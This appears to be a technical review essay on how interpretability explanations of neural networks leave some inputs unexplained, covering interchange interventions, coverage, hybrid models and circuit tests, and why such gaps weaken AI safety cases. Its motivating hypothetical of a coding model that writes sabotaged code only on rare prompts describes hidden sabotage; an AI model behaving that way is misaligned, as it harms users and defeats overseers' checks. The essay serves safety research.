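# Unexplained inputs in interpretability-based safety arguments

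## Explanations of neural networks, and what it means for one to abstain

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how neural networks turn inputs into outputs, including which quantities a network computes along the way, where it holds them and how later steps use them. Developers choose a training procedure but don't write these steps themselves. Training sets the network's weights, and researchers then have to work out what computation the weights perform. They propose an explanation, or interpretability hypothesis, which is a simple model that they claim describes the network's computation on some task. Many hope that explanations will help show that an AI system is safe, because a system can pass every test of its outputs and still contain a mechanism that misbehaves in situations nobody tested. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues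 (2026) call the assumption that understanding a system makes it safer largely untested.

Suppose a developer offers an explanation of this kind for a language model that writes software. On 95% of the prompts in a test set, the explanation matches the network's internal computation, and the computation it describes is harmless. The explanation does not cover the other 5%. The developer can correctly say that nobody has found an error in it, but the model will run on the other 5% too. If the model writes sabotaged code only when a prompt has some rare feature, and all the prompts with that feature are in that 5%, then the model is dangerous even though the explanation contains no mistakes.

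This developer needs a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. British nuclear engineers formally introduced the practice in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). Anthropic and Google DeepMind now include safety cases in their safety frameworks. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) divides a safety case into claims, evidence and arguments. Claims are true-or-false statements about the system, such as "this model does not write sabotaged code". Evidence is test results and other material that establishes facts, and arguments give the reasons why the evidence supports the claim. In the example, the evidence covers 95% of inputs but the claim covers all of them, so the argument has to address the remaining 5%.

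Some plans for safety arguments already include interpretability, though with reservations. According to the forum post *Anthropic three sketches of ASL-4 safety case components*, in 2024 Roger Grosse of Anthropic sketched three candidate safety cases for models with advanced strategic abilities, one of them based on mechanistic interpretability, and wrote that none fully dealt with the risk of sabotage. The talk *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* (2025) described a plan with three largely independent lines of argument, in which interpretability might help to show that a model does not intend sabotage, but the speaker had come to think the plan was not very workable at present. *Position* (2026) argues that behavioural tests cannot support the safety claims regulators now ask for. It also considers the objection that mechanistic evidence might add only "a veneer of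 causal explanation", and answers that if such evidence cannot reach the required standard, regulators should narrow the claims they ask developers to support.

### How researchers test an explanation

We cannot tell from a network's outputs alone which computation it performs. Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, trained GPT-2 small, a 12-layer language model from 2019, to add three whole numbers X, Y and Z, each between 1 and 10. The network got every sum right. It might add X and Y first, Y and Z first, or all three at once, and the answers would be the same on all 1,000 possible inputs.

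Researchers state one of these possibilities exactly by writing it as a high-level causal model, which has variables and, for each variable other than the inputs, a function that computes its value from other variables. The hypothesis that X and Y are added first has one intermediate variable, P = X + Y, and an output, O = P + Z. The network is also a causal model, but a far larger one, whose variables are its activations, the numbers that each layer computes and passes on. An explanation therefore also needs an alignment, which specifies which activations correspond to P. Pîslar and colleagues looked for P in a 256-dimensional subspace of a single layer's activations, using a search method that adjusts the alignment without changing the network. Explanations can also be pruned networks, compressed networks or circuits, which *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) lists alongside hand-written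 causal models. An explanation of any kind should match the network both on ordinary inputs and when researchers manipulate corresponding internal variables in the two.

The usual manipulation is the interchange intervention, which takes two inputs, a base and a source, and moves one internal value from the source's run into the base's run. Pîslar and colleagues illustrate it with 4 + 2 + 8 as the base and 3 + 9 + 7 as the source. In the causal model, P is 6 for the base and 12 for the source. Put the 12 in place of the 6, keep the base's Z of 8, and the output changes from 14 to 20. (The figure printed in the paper has 11 for 3 + 9, and so arrives at 19.)

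The researchers then run the network on the source and record the activations in the subspace aligned with P. They run it again on the base, overwrite that subspace with the recorded values at the chosen layer, and run the remaining layers. An output of 20 agrees with the explanation. An output of 14 would mean that the swap made no difference, so later layers do not use X + Y from that subspace. An output of 19, the source's own sum, would suggest that the subspace already holds the sum of all three numbers. An output of 13 would fit a subspace that holds only X (3 + 2 + 8) or only Z (4 + 2 + 7), which is one reason to try many pairs.

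Interchange intervention accuracy, or IIA, is the score that results:

IIA = (swaps after which network and causal model give the same output) ÷ (swaps tried)

*Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2022) defines it over every ordered pair of inputs. For the addition task, that means a million swaps for each intermediate variable. On larger tasks, researchers draw pairs at random.

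The same paper contains a network small enough to check by hand. It takes two inputs, a and b, each 1 for true or 0 for false, and should output "true" only when both are true. One internal unit computes 0.45a + 0.05b, the other computes 0.05a + 0.5b, and the network outputs "true" when their sum is more than 1. The explanation being tested is that the first unit stands for a and the second for b. If the base is (false, true) and the source is (true, false), carrying over the first unit gives the causal model two trues, so it outputs "true". The network adds 0.45 from the source to 0.50 from the base, gets 0.95, and outputs "false". Six of the 32 possible swaps (16 ordered pairs of inputs for each unit) fail, so the network has an IIA of 81.25% under this explanation, even though it is right on all four possible inputs.

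The swaps test an explanation's faithfulness, which is the degree to which it matches what the network computes and not only what it outputs. IIA is a common but imperfect measure of faithfulness. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) warns that a successful match can show less depending on the kind of alignment researchers allow. IIA is also an average, and a middling average is hard to interpret. Pîslar and colleagues ask whether an explanation is mostly right or completely misleading if 70% of swaps succeed.

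Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, show how much such a number can leave out. They trained GPT-2 small to evaluate the logical formula "(A and B) or C" and tested the hypothesis that a location in the middle of the network already held the final answer. The IIA was about 0.78. When they sorted the inputs by which swaps succeeded, they found that the failures followed a pattern, because the location held only C. When A and B are not both true, the formula's answer is C, so the hypothesis looked nearly perfect on those inputs. It broke down on inputs where A and B are both true.

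### Silent explanations and silent classifiers

A researcher who has found such a boundary can restrict the explanation to the inputs on one side of it. The explanation then abstains on the other inputs, meaning that it makes no claim about the network's internal computation on them. The inputs it makes a claim about are explained, and the rest are unexplained. Coverage is the share of inputs that are explained, under a stated distribution. Pîslar and colleagues call a version of this quantity the strength of a hypothesis. They compute it as the share of all possible inputs that they have not assigned to a trivial model, which makes no claim about internal steps and so cannot be wrong.

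An explanation's coverage depends on how often each input occurs, even when the explanation and the network stay the same. An explanation that covers 950 of the 1,000 sums has 95% coverage if every sum is equally likely, but only 50% if half of what users type comes from the other 50 sums. Researchers who restrict an explanation usually score it on swaps between two explained inputs. With a single causal model for all 950 sums, that means 902,500 of the million ordered pairs. The other 97,500 involve at least one unexplained input and do not count toward the score, so a perfect IIA on 95% of the inputs is based on about 90% of the possible swaps.

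Abstention has a longer history in machine learning, where it means something else. A selective classifier is a classifier with a reject option, and El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, describe its essence as giving up some coverage for higher accuracy. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) defines it formally as a pair of functions, one that makes predictions and a selection function g that gives 1 or 0 for each input. Where g gives 0, the system issues a special "abstain" symbol instead of a prediction, and somebody or something else has to deal with the case. In the medical and financial settings where designers want abstention, the case often goes to a human expert. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) extends this arrangement by weighing the cost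 of the review and the expert's error rate. *READY or Not* (2026) treats the human review as part of the system under evaluation, so the reviewer's mistakes count too.

An explanation with gaps also has a selection function, which marks the inputs it covers. Although the mathematics looks the same, this function does not offer the same reassurance, because it is part of the researchers' account of the network and does not filter the network's outputs. Where it gives 0, the network still runs and its output is used as usual.

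Suppose a classifier reads 1,000 scans and gets 60 wrong, and 45 of those errors fall among the 100 scans on which it is least confident. If it abstains on those 100 and a radiologist reads them instead, it makes 15 errors on the other 900, and its error rate falls from 6% to 1.7%. Patients are better off if the radiologist makes fewer than 45 mistakes on the 100. Now suppose an explanation disagrees with a network on 60 of 1,000 inputs, and 45 of those disagreements fall within one group of 100. If the explanation abstains on that group, its selective error, the rate of disagreement on explained inputs only, also falls from 6% to 1.7%. But the network's 1,000 outputs don't change, nobody reads the 100 unexplained inputs, and the network still does any harm it would have done on them.

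When a classifier abstains, the system behaves differently and a human has more work to do, whereas when an explanation abstains, only the researchers' claims change. This can still make those claims more honest, since a narrow true claim is better than a broad false one. It improves safety only if an engineer builds the selection function into the system, so that every input the explanation does not cover triggers a fallback such as refusal or human review. An explanation's abstention also differs from a language model's refusal to answer a request. A refusal is an output of the network, and an explanation may or may not cover the computation that produces it.

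### Unexplained inputs, unexplained components, unexplained activations

Researchers also call an explanation incomplete when it omits parts of the network, rather than inputs. A circuit is a subset of a network's components that researchers claim carries out a given behaviour. They commonly test this claim by replacing the activations of everything outside the circuit with values from another run and measuring how much of the behaviour remains. According to Barez and colleagues, a circuit typically explains 60–80% of the variance in a behaviour, and components outside it may still handle edge cases. The circuit may therefore fail to explain the output on those inputs. If researchers claim that the circuit explains the behaviour on all inputs, the explanation is wrong about these edge cases. It abstains on them only once the researchers withdraw that part of the claim.

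The other kind of gap concerns the activations. A sparse autoencoder is a small auxiliary network that rewrites an activation vector as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary, in the hope that each feature stands for something a person can recognise. The rewritten vector never matches the original exactly, and the difference is called the reconstruction error. Barez and colleagues express it as unexplained variance, which is the average squared error divided by the average squared distance of the activations from their mean.

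Unexplained variance is an average over inputs, and it is easy to confuse with the fraction of inputs that are unexplained. If all inputs lie equally far from the mean, an autoencoder that loses 5% of the variance on every input has the same 5% unexplained variance as one that reconstructs 19 inputs in 20 perfectly and does no better than guessing the mean on the twentieth. These are very different situations for someone worried about rare dangerous behaviour.

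The survey has a separate measure, behavioural coverage, that does count inputs. It is the fraction of inputs on which disabling or replacing the identified components changes the network's performance by more than some threshold. This comes closer to measuring how many inputs are explained, but researchers can misdescribe what a component does on an input even when it matters there. Even an autoencoder with no reconstruction error could leave every input unexplained, because it would list the features present on each input but not how later layers use them.

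## How an explanation comes to leave inputs out

At first, researchers treated the interchange test as all or nothing. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the test with a network that adds three digits. Under the paper's definition, a researcher can conclude that the network computes x + y at a given location only if the network and the causal model give the same output for every pair of inputs, so one failed swap in a million is enough to reject the explanation. Explanations of trained networks are rarely that exact, so researchers looked for a weaker claim they could still defend.

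Researchers can keep only the inputs on which the explanation works. Geiger, Richardson and Potts (2020), in *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment*, did this with BERT, a language model they had trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. "She owns a pug" implies "she owns a dog", but if both sentences contain "not", the implication is reversed. Their explanation was that BERT works out which of the two words is more general, stores the answer, and reverses it when it finds a "not". They tried about 7 million swaps at one location in BERT, one for each ordered pair of 2,678 examples, and searched for sets of examples in which every swap had the predicted result.

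The search found four such sets, with 98, 63, 47 and 37 examples, together about 9% of the data. The largest set used only 13 of the dataset's 69 more specific words, so BERT seems to treat a family of related words this way. The search could have missed larger sets, since it covered a single location and used a shortcut method.

### Combining several causal models

Pîslar and colleagues found this approach too rigid, because one failed swap still excludes an input. They allow a set of inputs to contain some failed swaps, up to a limit the researcher chooses. They also let the researcher try another causal model on inputs that don't fit the first, before leaving those inputs unexplained.

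Pîslar and colleagues had a reason to use more than one model to explain their addition network. Up to layer 4, they could locate X, Y and Z separately. By layer 11, they could locate only the complete sum. In between, every hypothesis about a single number or a partial sum succeeded on some swaps and failed on others. The hypothesis that the network adds X and Y first did better than those for the other two pairings, probably because GPT-2 processes text from left to right and can use X but not Z when it processes Y. They concluded that a middle layer holds different quantities for different inputs.

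A researcher can state this kind of hypothesis as a combined causal model, which divides the input space into cells and assigns one causal model to each. For an input in a given cell, that cell's model computes its intermediate variables as usual, and all the other models' variables take a null value. In the paper's example, the network adds X and Y first if X is at most 3, adds Y and Z first if X is 4, 5 or 6, and adds all three at once if X is above 6.

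The trivial model has one intermediate variable, the complete sum, which is also the output, so the model doesn't show how the network computed it. Pîslar and colleagues found that the trivial model scored 100% at every layer, including the early layers where the network had not yet added anything. Swapping its variable means replacing everything at that layer that affects the answer, so the network then gives the source input's answer, whatever computation it uses.

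Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, make the same point more generally. They measure how loose an explanation is by how much its possible implementations can differ. Any network has a trivial causal model, with a single variable that equals the network's output. If researchers place no limits on the alignment, every circuit that produces the right outputs implements this trivial model, so the model gives no information about the computation.

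The inputs in its cell therefore count as unexplained, and the strength of a combined model is

strength = 1 − (inputs assigned to the trivial model) ÷ (all possible inputs)

In the illustration, 400 of the 1,000 inputs have X above 6, so the strength is 0.6. A researcher can always get perfect faithfulness by assigning every input to the trivial model, but this reduces the strength to 0. Assigning every input to a single model with real internal structure raises the strength to 1, but then every failed swap lowers the faithfulness. The researcher has to choose a point between these extremes.

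### Choosing the inputs to leave out

Pîslar and colleagues draw an evaluation graph for each causal model to decide which inputs to assign to it. Every input is a node. Either input in a pair can be the base, so each pair has two possible swaps. The edge between the two inputs has a weight of 1 if both swaps succeed, 0.5 if one does and 0 if neither does. The IIA of a set of inputs is the average weight over all its pairs.

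Suppose there are only four inputs, A, B, C and D, and one causal model with these edges:

| Pair | Weight |
|---|---|
| A–B | 1 |
| A–C | 1 |
| B–C | 1 |
| A–D | 0.5 |
| B–D | 0 |
| C–D | 0 |

The weights of the six pairs add up to 3.5, so the IIA is 3.5/6, or about 0.58. If the researcher changes only the claim, by leaving out D, three pairs remain, all with weight 1. The IIA then rises to 1.0 and the strength falls to 3/4.

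With 1,000 inputs, nobody can try every possible subset, so Pîslar and colleagues use a greedy algorithm, which makes the best available choice at each step and never goes back. The researcher first sets a faithfulness threshold, λ. For each causal model, the algorithm sorts the inputs by how well connected they are in that model's graph. It goes down the list and keeps each input as long as the IIA of the kept set stays at or above λ. (This follows the pseudocode. The main text mistakenly has the algorithm stop when the IIA would exceed λ.) The model with the most kept inputs gets them as its cell. The algorithm then repeats this with the remaining inputs, and any it cannot place with another model go to the trivial model.

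In the four-input case, D comes last in the order. Any threshold λ above 0.58 excludes it and a threshold of 0.5 includes it, so the same explanation has a strength of 75% or 100% depending on λ. The paper's own example has eight inputs and a threshold of 0.4. One model keeps five inputs with an IIA of 0.45. The other three have no edges between them in the second model's graph, so they remain unexplained.

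The greedy method may not find the largest cell. At a threshold of 1, the task is to find the largest group of nodes that are all fully connected to each other, which is a hard computational problem. Pîslar and colleagues do not prove how close their algorithm gets to the largest group. So an input can be left unexplained because the search missed a better grouping, even if one of the causal models would have described it correctly.

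### What the experiments found

Pîslar and colleagues tested the method on two versions of GPT-2 small, at thresholds of 1, 0.95, 0.9 and 0.8. For the addition task, they studied layer 7 and all 1,000 inputs. Combined models covered more inputs than single ones at thresholds of 0.9 and above, but not at 0.8. Combining all the candidate models gave the best results.

The second task was to evaluate logical formulas such as "not (X and not Y)". X and Y can each be true or false, the connective is "and" or "or", and X, Y and the whole formula may each have a "not" in front, which makes 64 possible inputs. The network might evaluate the inside of the brackets first, or it might move the outer "not" inside by De Morgan's laws, which turn "not (X and Y)" into "(not X) or (not Y)". Each candidate model had one intermediate variable from one of these procedures. At layer 10, no single model covered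 more than half of the inputs at full faithfulness. Combining a model that tracks X with one that tracks X after its own "not" raised coverage to 75%, and another combination reached 88%. At a faithfulness threshold of 0.8, every model, single or combined, covered all 64 inputs.

The paper gives no baseline for these figures, so it is hard to know how impressive they are. Geiger, Richardson and Potts pointed out in 2020 that if a set contains only swaps that should leave the output unchanged, success does not show that the network uses the location at all. We can work out how much this matters from the definition of the logic task. Suppose a researcher claims that some location holds X, but the network ignores everything stored there. No swap at that location changes the output. The causal model also predicts no change if the base and the source have the same X, so every swap among the 32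 inputs where X is true succeeds. An ignored location can therefore "explain" 50% of the inputs at full faithfulness.

The researcher could then claim that a second ignored location holds X after its own "not". Of the 32 remaining inputs, 16 share the same value of this variable, so they form another perfect cell. Together, the two ignored locations cover 48 of the 64 inputs, or 75%, which matches the figure in the paper. A perfect score on 75% of the inputs therefore cannot rule out that GPT-2 ignored the locations that Pîslar and colleagues found, though this doesn't show that it did. The 88% result is better evidence, because two ignored locations could not reach it with that pair of models.

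The results at the 0.8 threshold are weaker still. If a location holds X, only a quarter of all swaps should change the output, so a location the model ignores would pass about 75% of them. The addition task is much less vulnerable to this problem. Only 100 of its 1,000 inputs share any given value of X, so an ignored location would cover 10% of the inputs at full faithfulness.

### What a high score can hide

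IIA is an average over pairs, so a cell with a high score can contain inputs that the explanation gets completely wrong. If 895 of 1,000 inputs swap perfectly with one another and the other 105 fail every swap, the whole set still has an IIA of just over 0.8. A threshold of 0.9 allows 51 such inputs, and a threshold of 0.95 allows 25. The greedy algorithm tends to include about as many as the threshold allows, because it is designed to keep as many inputs as possible and adds the worst-connected ones last. With a threshold below 1, an input therefore counts as "explained" if it belongs to a group whose average is high enough.

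At a threshold of 1, every input in a cell swaps perfectly with every other, but this is still a property of the group, since a single input has no pairs and therefore no IIA. Six inputs might form two trios, with perfect swaps inside each trio and failed swaps between them. Either trio would make a perfect cell, and if the researcher keeps only one, which three inputs count as explained depends on the order in which the algorithm takes them. Li and colleagues found groups like this, with high IIA within each group and low IIA between them.

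Combined models make the gaps between cells harder to see. If the base and source are in different cells, the source has only a null value for the variable the researcher wants to move. The combined model then makes no usable prediction, and the score leaves the pair out. Suppose a combined model explains 48 of the 64 logic inputs, split into two cells of 24. The 64 inputs form 2,016 pairs, but only 552 (27%) lie within a cell. The reported faithfulness can be perfect even though the researchers did not score the other 73%.

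Choosing the cells on the same data that produces the score also makes the score look better. Geiger, Richardson and Potts checked whether their sets could be luck by supposing that each pair of examples agrees or disagrees at random, like a coin toss. The expected number of perfectly consistent sets of size k among n examples is then

(number of ways to choose k examples from n) ÷ 2^(k(k − 1)/2)

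For their 2,678 examples, this is less than one in a hundred million for any size above 20, so their set of 98 was not a fluke of this kind. But for sets of 17, the formula gives several hundred, so a thorough search through pure noise could be expected to find 17 examples with a perfect IIA. If the researcher then tested the same explanation on new examples, about half of the pairs would fail.

This problem is limited for the two small tasks, because the researchers could test every input that exists. But they end up with a list of which inputs belong to which cell, not a rule for assigning new ones. No one can list every prompt that a deployed language model might receive, so a researcher would have to find the cells on a sample, state a rule that assigns new prompts to them, and then measure IIA on prompts not used to choose the rule. Pîslar and colleagues do not report such a test for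 their partitions, but Li and colleagues trained classifiers to predict which group an unseen input belongs to.

Strength is also limited because, unlike coverage, it gives every possible input the same weight. Almost all the strings of text that a language model could accept are gibberish that nobody will ever type, so a count of possible inputs would be a poor guide to the model in use. Equal weights also don't reflect danger. If a network does something harmful on exactly one input in 1,000, leaving that input out lowers strength by 0.1 percentage points, the same as leaving out any other.

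### Classifiers with a simple part and a black box

Other researchers divide up the input space in much the same way, but to build classifiers rather than to explain existing ones. Wang and Lin (2019), in *Hybrid Predictive Model*, start with an accurate black box, a model too complicated for people to follow, and look for inputs on which a simple model would do about as well. The simple model answers on those inputs and the black box answers on the rest. They define the system's transparency as the share of data that the simple model handles. Ferry, Laberge and Aïvodji (2023), in *Learning Hybrid Interpretable Models*, define transparency as the probability that an input drawn from the data distribution goes to the simple model, which is the same quantity as coverage.

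These systems avoid the problem of faithfulness on the inputs they explain. The simple model produces the answer itself, so it can't misdescribe how the system reached it. The answer can still be wrong, so researchers measure the simple model's accuracy. On the other inputs, the black box still produces the answer, without an explanation.

In *Partially Interpretable Models with Guarantees on Coverage and Accuracy*, Frost, Lipton and colleagues (2024) use a decision list, a series of if-then rules checked in order, as the simple model. In one example, the system classifies breast masses seen on mammograms. The first rule classifies a mass as benign if it is round and has a well-defined margin. Three rules cover 63% of the test cases, and a neural network decides the rest. The whole system is 79% accurate, within one percentage point of the neural network alone.

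Frost and colleagues' rules also have a property called sufficiency, which means that everyone who meets the condition in an explanation gets the same decision. Explanations that researchers fit to a black box afterwards often lack it. A bank might tell one applicant that it refused a loan because their salary was 15,000, then lend to someone who earns 10,000. Sufficiency can also fail in a hybrid system if a separate mechanism chooses which model to use, since two people who satisfy the same rule might go to different models. Frost and colleagues prevent this by using the rules to choose the model.

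Their algorithm is greedy too. At each step, it considers only rules that cover enough of the remaining examples, and it adds the one with the fewest mistakes per example covered. In this case, the researchers can prove a limit on how far the result can be from the best possible. If some list of k rules has coverage c and mistake rate b, the algorithm finds a list with at most 4k rules, coverage of at least c/2 and a mistake rate of at most 4b. So if five rules could cover 80% of the data with 2% mistakes, the algorithm will find at most 20 rules that cover at least 40% with no more than 8% mistakes. Other settings can guarantee a mistake rate of at most 1.25b, but with up to 10k rules and coverage that may be as low as c/10. The mistake rate counts only the examples that the rules cover, so the guarantee doesn't limit the black box's mistakes.

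On average across 13 datasets, the rules covered 68.6% of test examples, and accuracy fell by only 0.2 percentage points compared with the black box. Coverage ranged from 12.4% on a heart-disease dataset to 99.9% on one about criminal defendants. The system for the criminal-defendant dataset was almost completely transparent, but it was wrong a third of the time, as was the black box it replaced. Coverage measures how much of a system's decision-making we can see, and a system with high coverage can still make bad decisions.

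*Partially Interpretable Decision Trees* (Schwartz, Berton and van Erven, 2026) extends the idea to decision trees, which sort inputs into groups called leaves through a series of yes-or-no questions. The simplest method in the paper grows an ordinary tree and then decides, leaf by leaf, whether to hand the inputs over to the black box. Each example handed over adds a penalty, also written λ. Suppose a leaf has 100 training examples, on which the tree makes 12 mistakes and the black box makes 3. If λ is 0.05, the black box's mistakes plus the penalty total 3 + 5 = 8, which is less than 12, so the leaf is handed over. If λ is 0.10, the total is 13, and the tree keeps the leaf. The choice of λ decides which inputs go unexplained, much as the faithfulness threshold does for Pîslar and colleagues.

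Schwartz and colleagues prove that, for the same limit on the share of inputs handed over, this simple method's error exceeds that of the best possible tree by at most 12.5 percentage points, plus terms for imperfect training and for how unevenly the black box's errors are spread. If an ordinary tree without handovers can reach 5% error, the 12.5 points shrink to 4.5. The researchers warn that the bound becomes useless if the black box is much less accurate in some regions than in others. Very rare failures are a different problem, because they barely affect the bound. If the black box fails on one input in 1,000, the unevenness term is at most 0.001, and the average error stays low even if the tree hands over all of those inputs.

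They also tried the method on photographs of 200 bird species. A neural network first detects 112 concepts that people can understand, and a tree then either uses these concepts to name the species or passes the photograph to a black box. The system matched the accuracy of a standard model while the tree handled 57% of the photographs. Even for those, the explanation starts from the concepts and leaves out how the network got them from the pixels.

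Frost and colleagues give a sample size that is enough for coverage and the mistake rate to carry over from the training data to new data from the same source, even though the algorithm chose its rules using the training examples. For five rules chosen from 1,000 candidates, with coverage of at least one half, a margin of 10 percentage points and 95% confidence, their formula gives about 340,000 examples, roughly eight times the size of their largest dataset.

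Ferry and colleagues prove a bound on the error of the whole system, including the black box. They assume that some hybrid model of the chosen type makes no errors at all, and they acknowledge that the bound is loose. It is still informative about the unexplained inputs, because it contains a separate term for the black box:

H × (u·e^(−ε) + 1 − u)^M

Here H is the number of black boxes that training could have produced, u is the share of inputs that the black box handles, ε is the error rate that the user will tolerate, and M is the number of training examples. Ferry and colleagues use a small H of 2^36 in a toy example. With that H and an error tolerance of 10%, about 280 training examples would bring this term below 5% if the black box handled every input. If it handles only 5% of inputs, about 5,900 examples are needed, because only one in 20 falls in its region. The number of possible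 neural networks is vastly larger than 2^36, so a real system would need far more data. As a simple model takes over more of the inputs, the training data contain less evidence about how the black box behaves on the rest.

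## Which inputs are left unexplained

Suppose a network behaves dangerously on 20 of 10,000 inputs, and an explanation covers 95% of the 10,000. If the 500 unexplained inputs are random, about one of the dangerous inputs should be among them, and researchers could notice the other 19 while checking the explanation. But if the unexplained inputs share a feature that also triggers the dangerous behaviour, all 20 could be among the 500. In most studies that have looked, the unexplained inputs do have something in common. None of these studies found dangerous behaviour on those inputs, but most used tasks in which the network had no dangerous behaviour.

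### Sorting inputs by which swaps succeed

Li and colleagues developed a general method for finding the inputs on which an explanation works. They draw an interchangeability graph, which resembles the evaluation graph that Pîslar and colleagues use, except that two inputs share an edge only if the swap succeeds in both directions. They then search for a quasi-clique, a large group of inputs in which at least 98% of the pairs share an edge.

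The search runs once from each of the ten best-connected inputs. At each step it adds the input that keeps the group most densely connected, and it stops when any addition would bring the density below 98%. The largest of the ten groups becomes the first bucket of well-explained inputs. The method can then repeat the search on the remaining inputs, and any left at the end go into a final bucket. Any threshold below 100% allows a bucket to include some inputs that fail every swap, and at 98% that is about ten in 1,000.

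Li and colleagues trained classifiers to predict which new inputs would be left unexplained, and the classifiers did well in all three experiments. Such predictions would be impossible if the unexplained inputs were random, so the boundaries between explained and unexplained inputs are real features of the task or the network.

Before drawing the graph, Li and colleagues also remove every input that the network gets wrong, to separate failures of the explanation from the network's ordinary mistakes. This is reasonable if the goal is to test a hypothesis about how the network succeeds, and it removes few inputs. The network in the logic experiment was 99.7% accurate, and the one in the second experiment was more than 98% accurate.

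A filter that removes inputs the network gets wrong could remove the few that matter most to a safety argument. If a coding model writes sabotaged code on one prompt in 1,000, the filter removes that prompt as an error, and it is counted as neither explained nor unexplained. Suppose a researcher starts with 1,000 prompts, removes 20 that the network gets wrong, and finds that an explanation works on 400 of the other 980. The explanation covers 40% of the original 1,000, and 600 are unexplained, including the 20 that the researcher never tested.

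### Logic, lists and languages

The first experiment is the "(A and B) or C" task, in which a location that seemed to hold the final answer, with an IIA of about 0.78, turned out to hold only C. This explains most of the shortfall from a perfect score and leaves little to random failure. A, B and C are each true half of the time. If the source's C is true, the network and the explanation both give "true" after the swap. If C is false, they agree only when "A and B" has the same value in the base as in the source, which happens 62.5% of the time. A location that held only C would therefore have an IIA of 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.625, or about 0.81, which is close to the measured score.

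The inputs fell into two groups, depending on whether A and B were both true, and swaps succeeded within each group. The high score when both are true is weak evidence, because the answer is then always "true" and swaps would succeed even at a location the network ignored.

Li and colleagues used the boundary to improve the explanation. They added "A and B" to the causal model as a separate variable and found that the network held it almost perfectly at a later position in the text. At an earlier position the match was weaker, so they sorted the inputs again and found that this position held only A. After two rounds they had recovered the whole procedure and could rule out that the network computes "(A or C) and (B or C)", which always gives the same answers. The inputs had been unexplained because the causal model lacked a variable, and the researchers could explain them once they added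 it.

The second experiment used Gemma-2-2B-Instruct, a small language model from Google. Each prompt lists ten people who each fill a container with a drink, such as "John fills a cup with beer", and then asks who filled one of the containers. The proposed explanation is that the model works out the container's position in the list and retrieves the person at that position. To test it, Li and colleagues copied the model's activations at the end of one prompt (the source) into another (the base). If the explanation is right, then when the source asks about the third container and the base about the eighth, the model should name the third person in the base's list.

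Only 24% of the pairs in this graph had an edge. The explained bucket held mostly prompts about the first, second, third or last person, and the other bucket held mostly prompts about the fourth to the ninth. Yoav Gur-Arieh and colleagues had already found this pattern by checking the positions one by one, but the graph showed it without anyone specifying what to look for. If the questions are spread evenly over the list, the explanation covers about 40% of the prompts. The model answers nearly all the others correctly too, so it either finds the people in the middle some other way or stores their position somewhere else.

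This is the most convincing of the three cases. If the model ignored the activations the researchers copied, a swap would pass only when both prompts asked about the same position, as about one pair in ten does. A location the model ignores could therefore explain one position at a time, but not four together, because most swaps among the four should change the answer.

In the third experiment, Llama-3.1-8B, a language model from Meta, completes sentences such as "People in Paris speak". Li and colleagues trained an alignment to find a part of the model's activations that holds a city's language but not its country, continent, time zone or coordinates. On new examples, the IIA was only 14.3%. When they sorted the cities, they found an English-speaking group and a Spanish-speaking group, each with an IIA of about 98%. The other cities fell into a mixed group with a very low IIA. Li and colleagues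 concluded that the alignment separates a few major languages but doesn't capture language in general.

The 98% is weak evidence that the explanation works for English and Spanish, because swapping two cities that share a language should leave the answer unchanged. The test might also succeed for two French-speaking or two Arabic-speaking cities, but Li and colleagues do not report separate scores for the languages in the mixed group, and any group that combines many languages would have a low average. Some cities may therefore count as unexplained only because too few others in the data share their language.

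Li and colleagues tested relatively simple hypotheses, most with a single variable. They warn that when several variables interact, small errors could add up until no large bucket has a high IIA. Their method also needs a researcher to supply the task and a candidate explanation.

### Testing circuits on their worst inputs

Researchers had found similar patterns earlier in small models by looking for the inputs on which a published circuit does worst. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) tested three circuits that their discoverers had each presented as explaining a whole task. Two are in GPT-2 small. The indirect object identification (IOI) circuit completes sentences such as "Sean gave a basketball to" with the name of the other person mentioned earlier. The greater-than circuit completes "The dispute lasted from the year 1694 to 16" with a later year.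 The third circuit, in a four-layer model, fills in the next parameter name in a Python function's documentation.

They ran each circuit on a clean prompt, with everything outside the circuit set to its values from a second, corrupted prompt. They then compared the circuit's probabilities for the next word with the full network's, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero if the two sets of probabilities are identical. If the full network is nearly certain of a name, a divergence of 5 means the circuit gives that name a probability of about 1 in 150.

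For each task they combined 1,000 clean prompts with 1,000 corrupted ones, which makes a million pairs. In the original tests, the two prompts in a pair had more in common. The IOI prompts, for example, mentioned the same place and object and differed only in the names. uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso allowed any clean prompt to go with any corrupted one, and then repeated the test with the original pairing:

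| Circuit | Mean, free pairing | Maximum, free pairing | Mean, original pairing | Maximum, original pairing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 5.15 | 14.64 | 0.59 | 8.83 |
| Python documentation | 3.91 | 12.07 | 1.38 | 9.97 |
| Greater-than | 2.09 | 5.31 | 0.08 | 0.60 |

The stated reason for free pairing is that the published explanation of the IOI circuit is only about names, so the place and the object should not matter. This is a fair test of that explanation, but a harder one than the circuit's discoverers set. The results for free pairing are also inconsistent. In two of the ten worst IOI pairs, the circuit's most likely next word is the correct name, as it is for the network. Yet the reported divergences are above 13, which would mean that the circuit gives this name a probability below 1 in 400,000. That is impossible for the most likely of GPT-2's roughly 50,000 tokens. Some of the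 printed outputs or divergences must be wrong, so the results with the original pairing are safer to rely on.

Even with the original pairing, the IOI circuit does far worse on some prompts than on average. In each of the ten worst cases, the network names the right person and the circuit repeats the giver's name, as in "Jacob gave a necklace to Jacob". The network behaves normally on these prompts, but its correct answers depend on parts that the explanation leaves out.

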